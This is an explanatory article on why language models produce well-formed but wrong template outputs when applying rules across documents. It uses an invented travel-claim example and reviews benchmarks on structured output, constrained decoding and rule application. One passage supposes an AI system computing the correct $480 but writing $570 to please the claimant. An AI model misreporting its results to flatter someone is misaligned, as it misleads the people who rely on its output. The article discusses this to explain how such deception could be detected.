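# Why language models can fill a template correctly in form while misapplying the rule, especially across several documents

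## What does it mean to follow a template in form but not in substance?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of the work people give these models is clerical. Someone supplies a few documents and a case, then asks the model to apply the rule in the documents to the case and present the result in a template, which is a prescribed set of fields, headings or slots. The result might be a report with set headings or a data record that another program will read.

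A model can fill in every field of a template, in the right order and in an assured tone, and still misapply the rule, so the output looks finished but is wrong.

*Form* is whatever a checker can verify without knowing the right answer, such as whether the fields are present and in order, whether a number appears where the template calls for one, and whether the text is within the length limit. *Substance* is whether the content is right, meaning that the model chose the rule that governs the case, applied its conditions and exceptions to the facts, and arrived at correct values. An output that meets every requirement of form but fails in substance is a *well-formed wrong answer*.

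### A travel claim, worked through

The following case is invented. An employee wants money back for a hotel, and four documents bear on the claim.

- **Document A**, the travel policy: the company pays for hotels up to $200 a night, and refuses claims filed more than 60 days after the trip.
- **Document B**, an amendment: for bookings from 1 March the limit is $160 a night, unless the hotel is on the conference list. For overseas trips the deadline is 90 days.
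- **Document C**, the conference list: the hotel is not on it.
- **Document D**, the claim: an overseas trip, booked on 10 March, three nights at $190, filed on day 75.

The deadline comes first, because the company pays nothing on a late claim. Day 75 is past the 60 days allowed in A, but B allows 90 days for overseas trips like this one, so the claim is in time. The employee booked after 1 March and the hotel isn't on the list, so the limit is $160 a night. The company therefore pays $160 of the $190 rate for each of the three nights, which comes to $480.

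B is the *controlling document* on both points, the one whose provision governs the case when several documents are relevant to it. C matters too, because whether B's exception applies depends on the list.

A model that works from A alone refuses the claim, because 75 is more than 60. A model that takes the deadline from B and the limit from A approves the claim and pays the full price, 3 × $190 = $570, because $190 is under $200. It could also reach $570 by finding B's lower limit and then wrongly treating the hotel as a listed one. The first of those $570 answers might look like this in a five-field template, with the failures marked in the last column.

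| Field | What the model writes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | Travel policy as amended: overseas claims accepted within 90 days; hotels paid up to $200 a night | The deadline is right. **The limit is wrong**: B sets $160 for this booking |
| Facts | Overseas trip; booked 10 March; three nights at $190; filed on day 75 | Every fact is true. **One is missing**: the hotel is not on the conference list |
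| Calculation | $190 is within the $200 limit; 3 × $190 = $570 | The multiplication is right, **the limit is not** |
| Decision | Approve; pay $570 | **Wrong by $90**: the right amount is $480 |
| Confidence | High | **Unwarranted**: the entry fits the field whatever the answer |

A reader who redoes the multiplication and compares the facts with the claim finds no mistake. The only errors are one wrong number in the first row and one missing fact in the second, and the reader has to open B and C to find them.

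### The four combinations

Form and substance can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Substance right | Substance wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Form right** | All five fields, $480 | All five fields, $570 |
| **Form wrong** | A loose paragraph that reaches $480 by the right rule | A loose paragraph that refuses the claim as late |

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, used ChatGPT and one multiple-choice question under different output formats to illustrate three of the four combinations of right or wrong format and right or wrong answer. In one case the model answered correctly but failed to bold only the answer, in another it followed the format but answered incorrectly, and in a third it got both right. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, also distinguish task accuracy from compliance and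 point out that a model can have either without the other.

There is some evidence that form and substance vary separately in practice. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) put 600 business queries to 13 models and counted instruction violations separately from the correctness of the answers. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 86% correct, but GPT-4.1-mini had 1,077 violations and Claude Sonnet 4 had 731. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the violations include lapses of tone and scope as well as format, and Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge.

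Do and colleagues also define scores that can be used to count the four cases. In an invented set of 100 outputs, 70 are correct and well-formatted, 20 are well-formatted but wrong, 6 are correct but badly formatted, and 4 are wrong and badly formatted. The format score is the share of outputs in the required format, 90%. The "systematic" score counts only correct answers in that format, 70%. The true score counts all correct answers, regardless of format, 76%. The rate of well-formatted wrong answers is the format score minus the systematic score, 20%, so readers can't calculate it if an evaluation publishes only one of those two scores.

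The true score is hard to obtain, because a program often cannot find the answer inside a badly formatted output. Do and colleagues estimate it by dividing the systematic score by the format score, here 70/90, or about 78%. The estimate is exact only if badly formatted outputs are right as often as well-formed ones. In the invented hundred, 6 of the 10 badly formatted outputs are right, compared with 70 of the 90 well-formed ones, so the estimate is slightly higher than the true score of 76%. The error shrinks as the format score approaches 100%.

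### How software can guarantee the form

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns those scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, which the model then uses as input for the next step. The model therefore fills in the form one token at a time. If "Rule applied" is the first field, the model writes the $200 limit there before it has written any calculation, and then predicts the rest from text that includes that limit.

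A *schema* is a machine-readable template that states which fields an output must have and which values they may hold. Developers usually write schemas for JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. The standard language for these schemas is JSON Schema, which can fix the type of a field, the length of a list or the pattern a piece of text must match (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *JSONSchemaBench*). A schema for the travel claim might require the five fields, require the amount to be a number, and restrict "confidence" to low, medium or high.

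Models follow a schema most of the time when asked to. *Constrained decoding* makes this nearly certain by blocking any token that would break the schema. The software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. Before the model chooses each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero by setting their scores to minus infinity. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives an example with a single field named "value". An opening brace is valid at the start but not once the model has written the brace and the first letters of the field's name, so the software has to update the list of permitted tokens after every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that applying these limits at every step prevents the model from producing even an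 invalid beginning.

The schema does not change the relative odds of the valid values within a field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model has reached the slot for the nightly limit and gives 50% probability to "200", 30% to "160", and 20% to tokens that are not numbers. The schema allows only a number, so the software removes the last 20% and scales up the rest, to 62.5% for "200" and 37.5% for "160". The odds are still 5 to 3 in favour of "200", the wrong limit.

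A stricter schema can help a little. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, acknowledges that richer constraints can block some errors of type or scope. A developer could permit only 160 and 200 in that slot, which would exclude 1,600, but both limits are in the documents and either would pass. Capping the total at $600 (three nights at the old limit) would still allow $570. To be certain of excluding $570, the developer would have to write the correct limit into the schema, which would mean applying the rule for the model.

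The companies that sell this feature acknowledge that output can fit a schema and still be wrong. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40%. Training alone brought an August 2024 GPT-4o model to 93%, and constrained decoding brought it to 100%. In announcing the 100% score, OpenAI also warned that the model may still make mistakes in the values, such as a wrong step in an equation. In current documentation, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* tells developers that outputs can still contain mistakes, and Google's *Structured outputs* advises them to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

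Even correct form is not fully guaranteed. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three exceptions: the model may refuse the request, the output may be cut off at its length limit, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. Anthropic's grammar also does not enforce minimum and maximum values for numbers. Its software moves these limits into the field's description, and some of its tools check them after the model has finished. When Geng and colleagues ran six constrained-decoding systems on thousands of real schemas, the best system supported twice as many as the worst.

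Still, where constrained decoding works, it empties the bottom row of the table of four. In the invented hundred, assuming the constraint doesn't change accuracy, which is disputed, the ten badly formatted outputs become well-formed. Six of them were right and now count as successes, which is a real gain. The other four join the twenty well-formed wrong answers, so all 24 remaining errors are well-formed. Some of those errors used to stop the program that reads the record, and now the program accepts them.

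### What the failure is not

A *format error* violates the template's form, for example by leaving out the decision field or writing "about five hundred" where the schema requires a number. Software can catch these errors without checking the travel policy. The $570 template has no format errors.

An *invented fact* is a statement that the documents do not support. The model would have invented a fact if it had reached $570 by writing that the hotel appears on the conference list. In the template above, all the stated facts are true, and the error is in the choice of rule. Some grading schemes have no separate category for this error. Tripathi and colleagues sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstained, and the $570 answer counts as hallucinated only because their definition includes unsupported inferences. A count of hallucinations under this definition mixes invented facts with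 misapplied rules.

*Refusal* can mean two things here. If the model reads only document A and enters "refuse the claim" as its decision, it has done the task but given a well-formed wrong answer. The model itself refuses when it declines to do the task at all, usually for safety reasons. OpenAI's interface reports this kind of refusal in a separate field, and Anthropic's marks it with a special stop reason, so a developer can tell it from a completed template.

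*Deliberate deception* is the hardest to rule out and the easiest to allege. One system might overlook B's lower limit, while another works out $480 but writes $570 because the higher figure will please the employee. Both would produce the same five entries, word for word, including "high" for confidence, so the output alone can't show intent. A case for deception needs evidence from outside the template, such as a record of the intermediate work or tests in which the answer changes with who stands to gain. Without that evidence, the output shows only that the system misapplied the rule.

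### Where format checking came from

The habit of scoring models on form can be traced to *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which set out to measure whether models follow instructions. Human graders were slow and expensive, a grading model could itself be wrong, and an instruction such as "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. The paper's test, IFEval, therefore uses only instructions that a simple program can verify. It contains 541 prompts built around 25 types of instruction. The best model tested, GPT-4 as of November 2023, followed all the checkable instructions in 77% of prompts.

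Nearly all of the 25 types concern form, such as the number of words or paragraphs, capital letters, bullet points, a title in double brackets, or output in JSON. One type tells the model to answer with one of several given options, and the program checks only that the answer is one of them, not that it is correct. In one sample prompt, a user asks for an answer of fewer than 487 words on who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when. The test checks only the word limit, so a response with the wrong builder, city and year would pass.

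That design is a fair test of instruction-following, which is all Zhou and colleagues claimed for it. Purpura and colleagues object that some of its constraints, such as a quota of words in capitals, have little to do with real use. Later tests have added more varied constraints and combinations of them. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes how researchers have also used the method in training, through reinforcement learning in which the model is rewarded for passing verifiable checks.

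## How often is a correctly formatted answer wrong?

The rate depends heavily on the task and the model. In studies that score form and substance separately, the share of well-formed outputs marked wrong or incomplete ranges from about 1%, for a small OpenAI model summarizing reports, to 98%, for a very small Google model taking restaurant orders.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. The researchers gave 21 models a passage, a question and a JSON schema, then compared every value in the output with a reference answer. The main set has 5,000 questions, each needing facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. In one example, the question is whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito share a nationality. The first paragraph describes Ashby as American, and the second describes Ippolito as Italian. The schema requires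 a true-or-false answer and a list of both directors with their nationalities.

The median model met the schema in 97.5% of its outputs, while the most accurate model, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values right. Singh and colleagues write that models with more than 97% compliance got 69 to 83% of values right, but their results table shows 75 to 83% for those models. The 69% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B, which met the schema in only 85.8% of its outputs.

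GPT-OSS-20B scores so low partly because Singh and colleagues give no credit for any value in an output that breaks the schema. Dividing each model's value score by its compliance rate removes most of that penalty. GPT-OSS-20B then gets about 81% of values right, close to GPT-5.4. The range across all 21 models narrows to 76% to 85%, so roughly 15 to 24% of the values in valid outputs were wrong by this benchmark's standard.

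| Model | Outputs that meet the schema | Values right, all outputs | Values right, valid outputs only (approx.) | Records with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 82.5% | 83% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 82% | 45.9% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 76% | 38.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 81% | 37.6% |

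Error rates are much higher for whole records than for single values, because one wrong value makes the whole record wrong. GPT-5.4 met the schema almost every time but got every value right in 48.6% of records, so about 51% of its records were correctly formatted but had at least one wrong value.

That 51% is probably too high, because a value counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly. "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. The schema in the directors example also requires a free-text "reasoning" field, which a model is very unlikely to match word for word if the reference includes it. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score rose from 82.5% to 88.7%.

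They also tested the models on text transcripts of 209 PDF documents and 115 meetings. The best value scores were 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings, whose transcripts were about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages. Strict matching accounts for some of the drop, since partial credit roughly doubles the best meeting score, to 46.4%. The models also made real errors, such as giving a product's target age as 25 to 35 years when the meeting had set it at 15 to 35.

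For all these figures, Singh and colleagues put the models at a disadvantage by switching off *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, wherever the provider allowed it. GPT-5.4 beat the older GPT-4.1 by only 1.4 percentage points on the Wikipedia questions, but that comparison can't show how the two would differ with reasoning on.

### Five ways for a record to fail

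Singh and colleagues sort the failures into five types. The travel claim from the previous section can illustrate each one.

| Error type | In the travel claim | How often, on the 5,000 Wikipedia questions | Would a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse failure: the output is not valid JSON | A closing brace is missing | None for six models; 13.2% of outputs for GPT-OSS-20B | Yes |
| Schema violation: valid JSON in the wrong structure | There is no decision field | With parse failures, 2.5% of outputs for the median model | Yes |
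| Value error: right structure, wrong content | The amount is $570 | 17 to 25% of values for models above 97% compliance | No |
| Missing path: an expected entry is absent | A list of the three nights has two entries | From 0.4% of entries (GPT-5.4) to 14.7% (GPT-OSS-20B) | Only if the schema requires the entry |
| Type mismatch: right value, wrong data type | The amount is the text "480" instead of a number | From 0.03% to 14.2% of values | Yes |

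Value errors are the most common type. A misapplied rule would count as a value error, but so would a misread number, an invented fact or a harmless rewording, and the benchmark doesn't count these separately.

### Orders that break the restaurant's rules

Rules play a larger part in a test of restaurant orders by Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*. Li wrote a seven-item menu with sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary labels, and 300 customer requests to go with it. For each request the model had to accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it on safety grounds, and record the details in JSON. Li ran four open models twice, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider's software enforcing it. These are the results with enforcement:

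| Model | Valid form | Right decision | Whole record right | Accepted an order it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 98.7% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 69.7% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 78.0% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 61.0% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

GPT-OSS 120B also reached 100% validity without enforcement, and 83.0% of its records were right. Its failures look mild because it made the right decision in all but four of the 300 cases. It got only 37% of records right on requests that conflicted with a customer's diet, but most of those errors must be in the details it recorded alongside a correct decision.

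Gemma-2-2B's 61% for decisions is close to what a system would score by accepting every order. Six of Li's ten categories contain orders that the model should accept, so that system would score about 60%. Gemma accepted nearly everything, since Li's totals imply that it accepted at least 117 of the 120 orders it should have refused or queried.

In some of these errors, the model clearly misapplied a rule. One customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries", and Qwen3 recorded fries with cheese sauce. Another wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen3 recorded avocado in both. Both records were valid JSON that a kitchen's software would have accepted.

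### Does enforcing the form improve the content?

Getting the format right helps a little, mostly because some answers were correct but badly formatted. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured this with tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to run a function. The test items came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark that checks whether the model chose the expected function and supplied the right arguments.

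Enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 0.845 to 1.000, but its accuracy rose only from 0.520 to 0.575. If both rates cover the same calls, the share of calls that were valid but wrong grew from 0.325 to 0.425, making the remaining errors harder for software to catch. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar rise in valid but wrong answers, reported in Ray's *The Constraint Tax* (2026).

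Enforcement changed nothing for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in Verma's test because every call from both models was already valid. About 45% of those calls were wrong. The models differed more when no available function suited the request. Mistral-7B correctly made no call in only 46% of those cases, compared with 79% for Llama and 91.5% for Qwen3-8B. Verma did not keep the version of the scoring package or the list of test items, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

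In Li's restaurant test, enforcing the output format raised Llama-3.1-8B's valid outputs from 68.7% to 100%. Fully correct records rose from 31.7% to 36.0%, a gain that could be due to chance. Unsafe acceptances fell from 13.3% to 8.3%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues tried enforcement on their meeting transcripts with three models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the share of correct values from 23.7% to 27.0% and the share of valid outputs from 86.0% to 95.6%. Among valid outputs, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for each model, so nearly all of Gemini's gain came from having fewer records thrown out. With GPT-5.4, enforcement lowered the share of valid outputs from 86.9% to 80.8%.

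### Errors in accepted business records

Shapiro and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on five office tasks, using six ways of connecting it to a Python program. They ran each of 300 cases three times under each setup, for 5,400 runs in all, and an automatic scorer flagged any output that scored below 0.99 out of 1.

| Task | Outputs that passed the schema | Flagged by the scorer | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
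| Answering policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarizing reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

The policy questions are the closest of the five to applying a rule from a document, and they have the highest rate of flags. Human reviewers have not yet checked these outputs, so the flags are not confirmed errors. Most flags on the policy questions also seem to reflect small shortfalls. Three of the six setups produced about three-quarters of the accepted answers, and their average scores were 0.97 to 0.98.

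The study is less informative about how often GPT-4o-mini gets the form right. All six setups used the same model, but three produced valid output almost every time and the other three did so in fewer than 40% of runs. One of the weak setups then reached 100% in a small follow-up test, which suggests that the connecting software caused many of the failures.

### Right answers in the wrong format

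In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite failure, correct answers in an unusable format, using school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. Without any formatting instructions, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 77 to 85% of the problems but never produced valid JSON, which is unsurprising because they hadn't been asked for it.

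In a fairer test, Galeone and colleagues did ask for JSON. Gemma 2-9B solved 88.4% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 95.7%, but the checker rejected every output because both models wrapped the JSON in the markers used to display code in a chat window. After an automated search for better instructions, which included telling the models to leave out the markers, 87.4% of Gemma's outputs and 95.2% of GPT-4o's were both correct and valid.

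Constrained decoding was a less effective remedy. With it, the three small models produced outputs that were both correct and valid between 15% and 52% of the time, and more than half of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates of one another.

An output can therefore have the right format and the wrong content, or the reverse. Galeone and colleagues also found a few valid outputs in which the "reasoning" field reached the correct number but the "answer" field held a different one. These made up 1.5 to 1.8% of the failures that remained after the search for better instructions.

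### Which of these errors are misapplied rules?

We can't tell from these studies how often a model misapplies a rule, because a wrong value can have many causes. Singh and colleagues mostly asked for facts that appear in the text, so writing 25 for 15 is a misreading. A wrong tool call may mean that the model misunderstood the request. Li's error labels come closer to measuring misapplied rules. With enforcement on, the model accepted an order it should have stopped under the restaurant's rules in 16.1% of all outputs, while 5.4% had a wrong quantity or size.

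The tasks are also simpler than the travel claim. Li's models worked from one menu, and Shapiro and colleagues' models worked from one policy at a time. The Wikipedia questions require a model to combine paragraphs, but no paragraph overrides another as document B overrides the travel policy. A model could do well on all of these tasks and still be poor at finding the controlling document.

The evidence is also limited because the worst results come from models with 2 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. GPT-OSS 120B made almost no wrong decisions on the same restaurant orders that Gemma-2-2B handled poorly.

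### What professional graders found

In two 2026 studies of larger models, professionals graded long written answers. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 tasks based on cases from their own work, then grade the answers of six leading models. The experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and communication, and checked it against 5 to 10 requirements for that task.

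Reasoning was the weakest quality overall, and communication was among the stronger ones, though GPT-5.5 scored relatively poorly on it. An answer's communication score had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of its other scores. This may be because better answers are better in every respect, or because good presentation led graders to give higher marks for the other qualities.

The models did better on the general scores than on the checklists. Claude Fable 5, the best of the six, averaged 4.14 out of 5 on the five qualities but met only 61.9% of the checklist requirements. Experts' own answers, written for 33 of the tasks, averaged 4.33 and met 94.9%. Claude Fable 5 therefore came close to the experts on general quality but included much less of the required content. The comparison favours the experts, though, because they had written the checklists themselves. They had also rewritten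 each task, about 30 times on average, until an automatic grader found that a smaller model met no more than 60% of the task's checklist.

The gap between presentation and reasoning is wider in medicine. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five clinical cases. The prompts asked for set formats, such as a structured table or a ranked list of diagnoses, and clinicians marked the answers against 184 criteria. All three models met every style criterion and 87.5% of the instruction-following criteria, but only 28 to 42% of the reasoning criteria.

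These figures exaggerate the gap. Ismail and colleagues kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%, so low reasoning scores were almost guaranteed. The perfect style score is based on only five criteria, and the instruction score on eight. Professional rubrics often have few items of this kind. In *ProfBench* (2025), another set of expert-written criteria, style accounts for 3.0% of the total.

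The individual errors are more informative than the percentages because some are misapplied rules. One case involved a pregnant woman with asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Labetalol is a standard treatment for pre-eclampsia, but it can narrow the airways, so a doctor should assess how severe the asthma is and weigh the risk before prescribing it. All three models treated this conditional warning as an absolute ban on the drug.

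## Why do models misapply a rule they have been given in full?

To apply a rule, a model has to find the one that governs the case, test its conditions against the facts, check for exceptions, carry each intermediate result forward, and combine the results into an answer. The travel claim involves about six such steps: choosing the deadline, comparing it with the filing date, choosing the nightly limit, checking the conference list, carrying the limit into the calculation, and working out the payment.

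Each of these steps is easy, but small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all six right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). About one claim in four would then contain a mistake, even though the model would fill in all five fields nearly every time.

| Accuracy on each step | All 3 steps right | All 6 steps right | All 14 steps right |
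|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 23% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 49% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 87% |

Real steps aren't independent. A model that overlooks document B, the amendment, gets the deadline and the limit wrong together, so its mistakes fall on fewer claims than the table implies. Some mistakes also don't change the result. If the hotel had cost $150 a night, the payment would have been the same under either limit. The arithmetic explains why long rules are risky, but measuring the actual error rate requires testing.

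### Do models fail to find the rule or to apply it?

A model given the full text of the rules must still work out which ones matter, so a wrong answer can come from failing to find the relevant rules or from misapplying them. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these two causes separately. Its 240 cases cover six fields, including tax, procurement and game rules. The facts of each case are spread over several files, and the average case depends on nine rules. Eleven models worked as *agents*, meaning they could search files and run code over up to 200 steps, and each submitted its result as JSON.

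In one version of the test, the model received the original rule documents and had to find the relevant rules itself. In another, it received a verified list of the rules the case needed, including how they depend on one another, and only had to apply them.

GPT-6.1-Sol had the best score with the rules supplied, 60.43 out of 100, compared with 55.29 when it had to find the rules itself. A wrong answer scores zero and a right answer scores between 0 and 100 for its reasoning, so GPT-6.1-Sol must have answered at least 60% of the cases correctly when given the rules. Supplying the rules raised every model's average score by only 3 to 10 points, so most of the failures remained even when the models had the right rules.

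Another of the paper's results seems to conflict with this. Yuan and colleagues sorted GPT-6.1-Sol's failed attempts by the earliest error that decided the outcome, and 54.9% were errors in selecting rules. The model had the relevant material but chose the wrong rules, chose too few, or missed an exception. These errors could have lowered its score by as much as 25 points, yet supplying the rules raised it by only 5. The most likely explanation is that many of these cases contain several traps. A model that gets past the first one with help can still fall into the next, and the classification records only the first.

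One of the failed attempts shows how a model can find a rule and still misapply it. In a fantasy game, a protective spell leaves a character with one health point the first time an injury would reduce their health to zero, and then the spell ends. A patient with 12 points and an active spell suffers a 100-point injury, which uses up the spell. Two more injuries and a bad dice roll then kill the patient within 15 seconds, and a rescuer revives the patient at 60 seconds.

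Qwen3.8-Flash had read the spell's rule by its 12th step, but it treated the spell as unused because the patient's health had never reached zero. It therefore kept the patient alive on one health point through every later injury and recorded the revival as having no effect. It kept checking its output until step 57 but didn't find the mistake. GPT-6.1-Sol ended the spell at the right moment and solved the whole case in 34 steps.

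When the models had to find the rules themselves, their average score fell from 76.5 on cases with up to three rules to 23.6 on cases with 14 or more. Errors compounding across rules would produce a drop almost as large. A model that handled each rule correctly 91.5% of the time would get about 77% of three-rule cases right and about 29% of 14-rule cases.

The number of rules doesn't explain everything, though, because the fields differ too much. These are GPT-6.1-Sol's scores:

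| Field | Average number of rules per case | Score with the rules supplied | Score when it had to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Game rules | 5.6 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 68.0 | 59.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| PostgreSQL (database software) | 13.9 | 25.2 | 25.5 |

Even when given the rules, GPT-6.1-Sol did about twice as well on tax cases as on procurement cases, although tax cases involve more rules. One possible reason is that much of the tax material is program code, which an agent can follow line by line. Models have probably also seen a lot of US tax material in training. The study doesn't test either explanation.

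Finding the rule still matters in individual cases. In one tax case, the taxpayer had a short-term loss of $5,000 and a long-term gain of $35,000, which one rule combines into a net gain of $30,000. When Qwen3.8-Flash was given that rule, it calculated the correct tax of $15,644 in six steps. When it worked from the original files, it never found the rule, used the loss alone as the net figure, and reported a tax of $16,564.

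### What goes wrong between the rule and the answer

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the middle of the process more closely, using 96 scenarios that each require five rules from a pool of 200. Each rule began as a simple "if this, then that" statement. Five rounds of additions, such as extra conditions, exceptions and overrides, brought the average length to 71 words. Eleven models answered a question about each scenario and cited the rules they used by number. Another model graded the answers on nine qualities, giving full marks or none for each.

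The models did far better on the form of their answers than on the reasoning:

| Quality | Share of available marks earned |
|---|---|
| Adding no outside facts | 91% |
| Citing rules in the required format | 83% |
| Applying the cited rules to the facts | 38% |
| Reaching a final answer that follows from the reasoning | 36% |
| Handling exceptions and conflicts | 30% |
| Reaching correct intermediate conclusions | 21% |
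| Following the chain of dependencies between rules | 14% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 53.8 out of 100, on scenarios whose rules came from one type of source. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, 50.3, on scenarios that mixed sources.

Yu and colleagues describe three typical failures. In one, a model correctly worked out the state of several plans but never applied the rule that turns those states into definite payments, so it reported the payments as still undecided.

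In another, a model **reversed an exception**. The rule was that unpaid fees accrue interest unless there is an effective written forbearance agreement, which is a creditor's promise not to collect for a time. The scenario contained only an email promising to send a draft later, so the exception didn't apply and the fees accrued interest. The model had the right rule and noticed that there was no written agreement, but concluded that its absence stopped the interest. The same mistake in the travel claim would be to pay the higher rate because the hotel isn't on the conference list.

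In the last case, a model **lost an intermediate conclusion**. It correctly found that a corrected disclosure ruled out any notification or escalation. It then treated the matter as closed and applied two later rules that depended on this finding as if it had never made it.

These failures often occur together. Of the 1,056 answers, 72% missed at least one of the five rules, and 87% failed to connect the steps properly. Of the roughly 290 answers that cited all five rules, 66% misapplied at least one, and 75% failed to connect the steps. Yuan and colleagues also found, using a different design, that finding every rule doesn't guarantee using them correctly.

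Giving a model only the five rules it needs removes most of the search problem. This raised the score of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the weaker models, from 25.4 to 40.5, a large improvement but still below half marks. Scores also tended to be lower on scenarios that needed longer chains of reasoning, averaging 68 for two consecutive steps and 31 for four, though the relationship was loose (rank correlation −0.29 across the scenarios).

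Two features of the design probably make the models look worse than they are in normal use. Like Singh and colleagues, Yu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes wherever they could. The grading is also strict, because an answer that gets most of a dependency chain right can still receive no credit for that chain. The grading model agreed reasonably well with human graders (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84), but the humans agreed more closely with each other (0.94 to 0.98).

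### Exceptions to exceptions

The reversed exception involved a single "unless". Many rules have several, as in "A is required unless B, unless C", and a model then has to track which exceptions cancel others. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested these exception chains. The paper comes from Aethis, a company developing a rule engine to replace language models in such decisions, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that models fail.

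One of their tests uses an invented law on who may fly a spacecraft:

- A pilot needs at least 500 flight hours and a licence.
- Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
- The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

A pilot therefore meets this part of the law in any of three ways:

(500 hours **and** a licence) **or** (age 60 or over **and** not orbital) **or** (1,000 hours)

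Each way is enough by itself. The three pilots below meet all the other requirements, so all three are eligible.

| Pilot | 500 hours and a licence? | Age exemption? | 1,000 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | No | No | **Yes** |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licensed, orbital mission | **Yes** | No, the mission is orbital | No |
| Aged 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital mission | No | No | **Yes** |

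In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all three pilots on each of three attempts, while GPT-5.4 accepted all three every time. Simpson and colleagues think that models confuse the two exemptions and treat the one for experienced pilots as if it also depended on age. That explanation fits the first and third pilots but not the second, who loses the age exemption without having needed it. The researchers based their explanation on the pattern of answers and didn't study what happens inside the model.

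Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. All seven errors were false negatives, in which the model rejected someone who was eligible. The researchers then ran each of those seven cases ten more times, and the model got all 70 runs wrong, so the failures weren't random. Taking the most common of several answers, a popular way to reduce random errors, would not have helped. The researchers repeated only the cases the model had already failed, so this result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 usually fails on exception chains.

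A prompt aimed at the fault lowered the model's accuracy from 61 to 44 out of 68. Simpson and colleagues told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. False negatives fell from seven to four, but the model also accepted 20 ineligible people, a mistake it hadn't made before. One of them was a pilot with 499 flight hours, one short of the minimum. The new instructions seem to have made the model more likely to grant exemptions but no better at identifying who qualified. The same prompt caused only one error in GPT-5.4, which had made none. Only one prompt was tested, so a better one might avoid the problem.

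Most of the original failures disappeared when the researchers repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompt, software and model names. Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right. GPT-5.4, which had got 56 of 58 insurance cases right, now got all of them right, along with 16 new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly, from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft cases. Chance can't easily explain the change in Opus 4.6, because its earlier failures had been so consistent. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the providers changed the models without announcing it.

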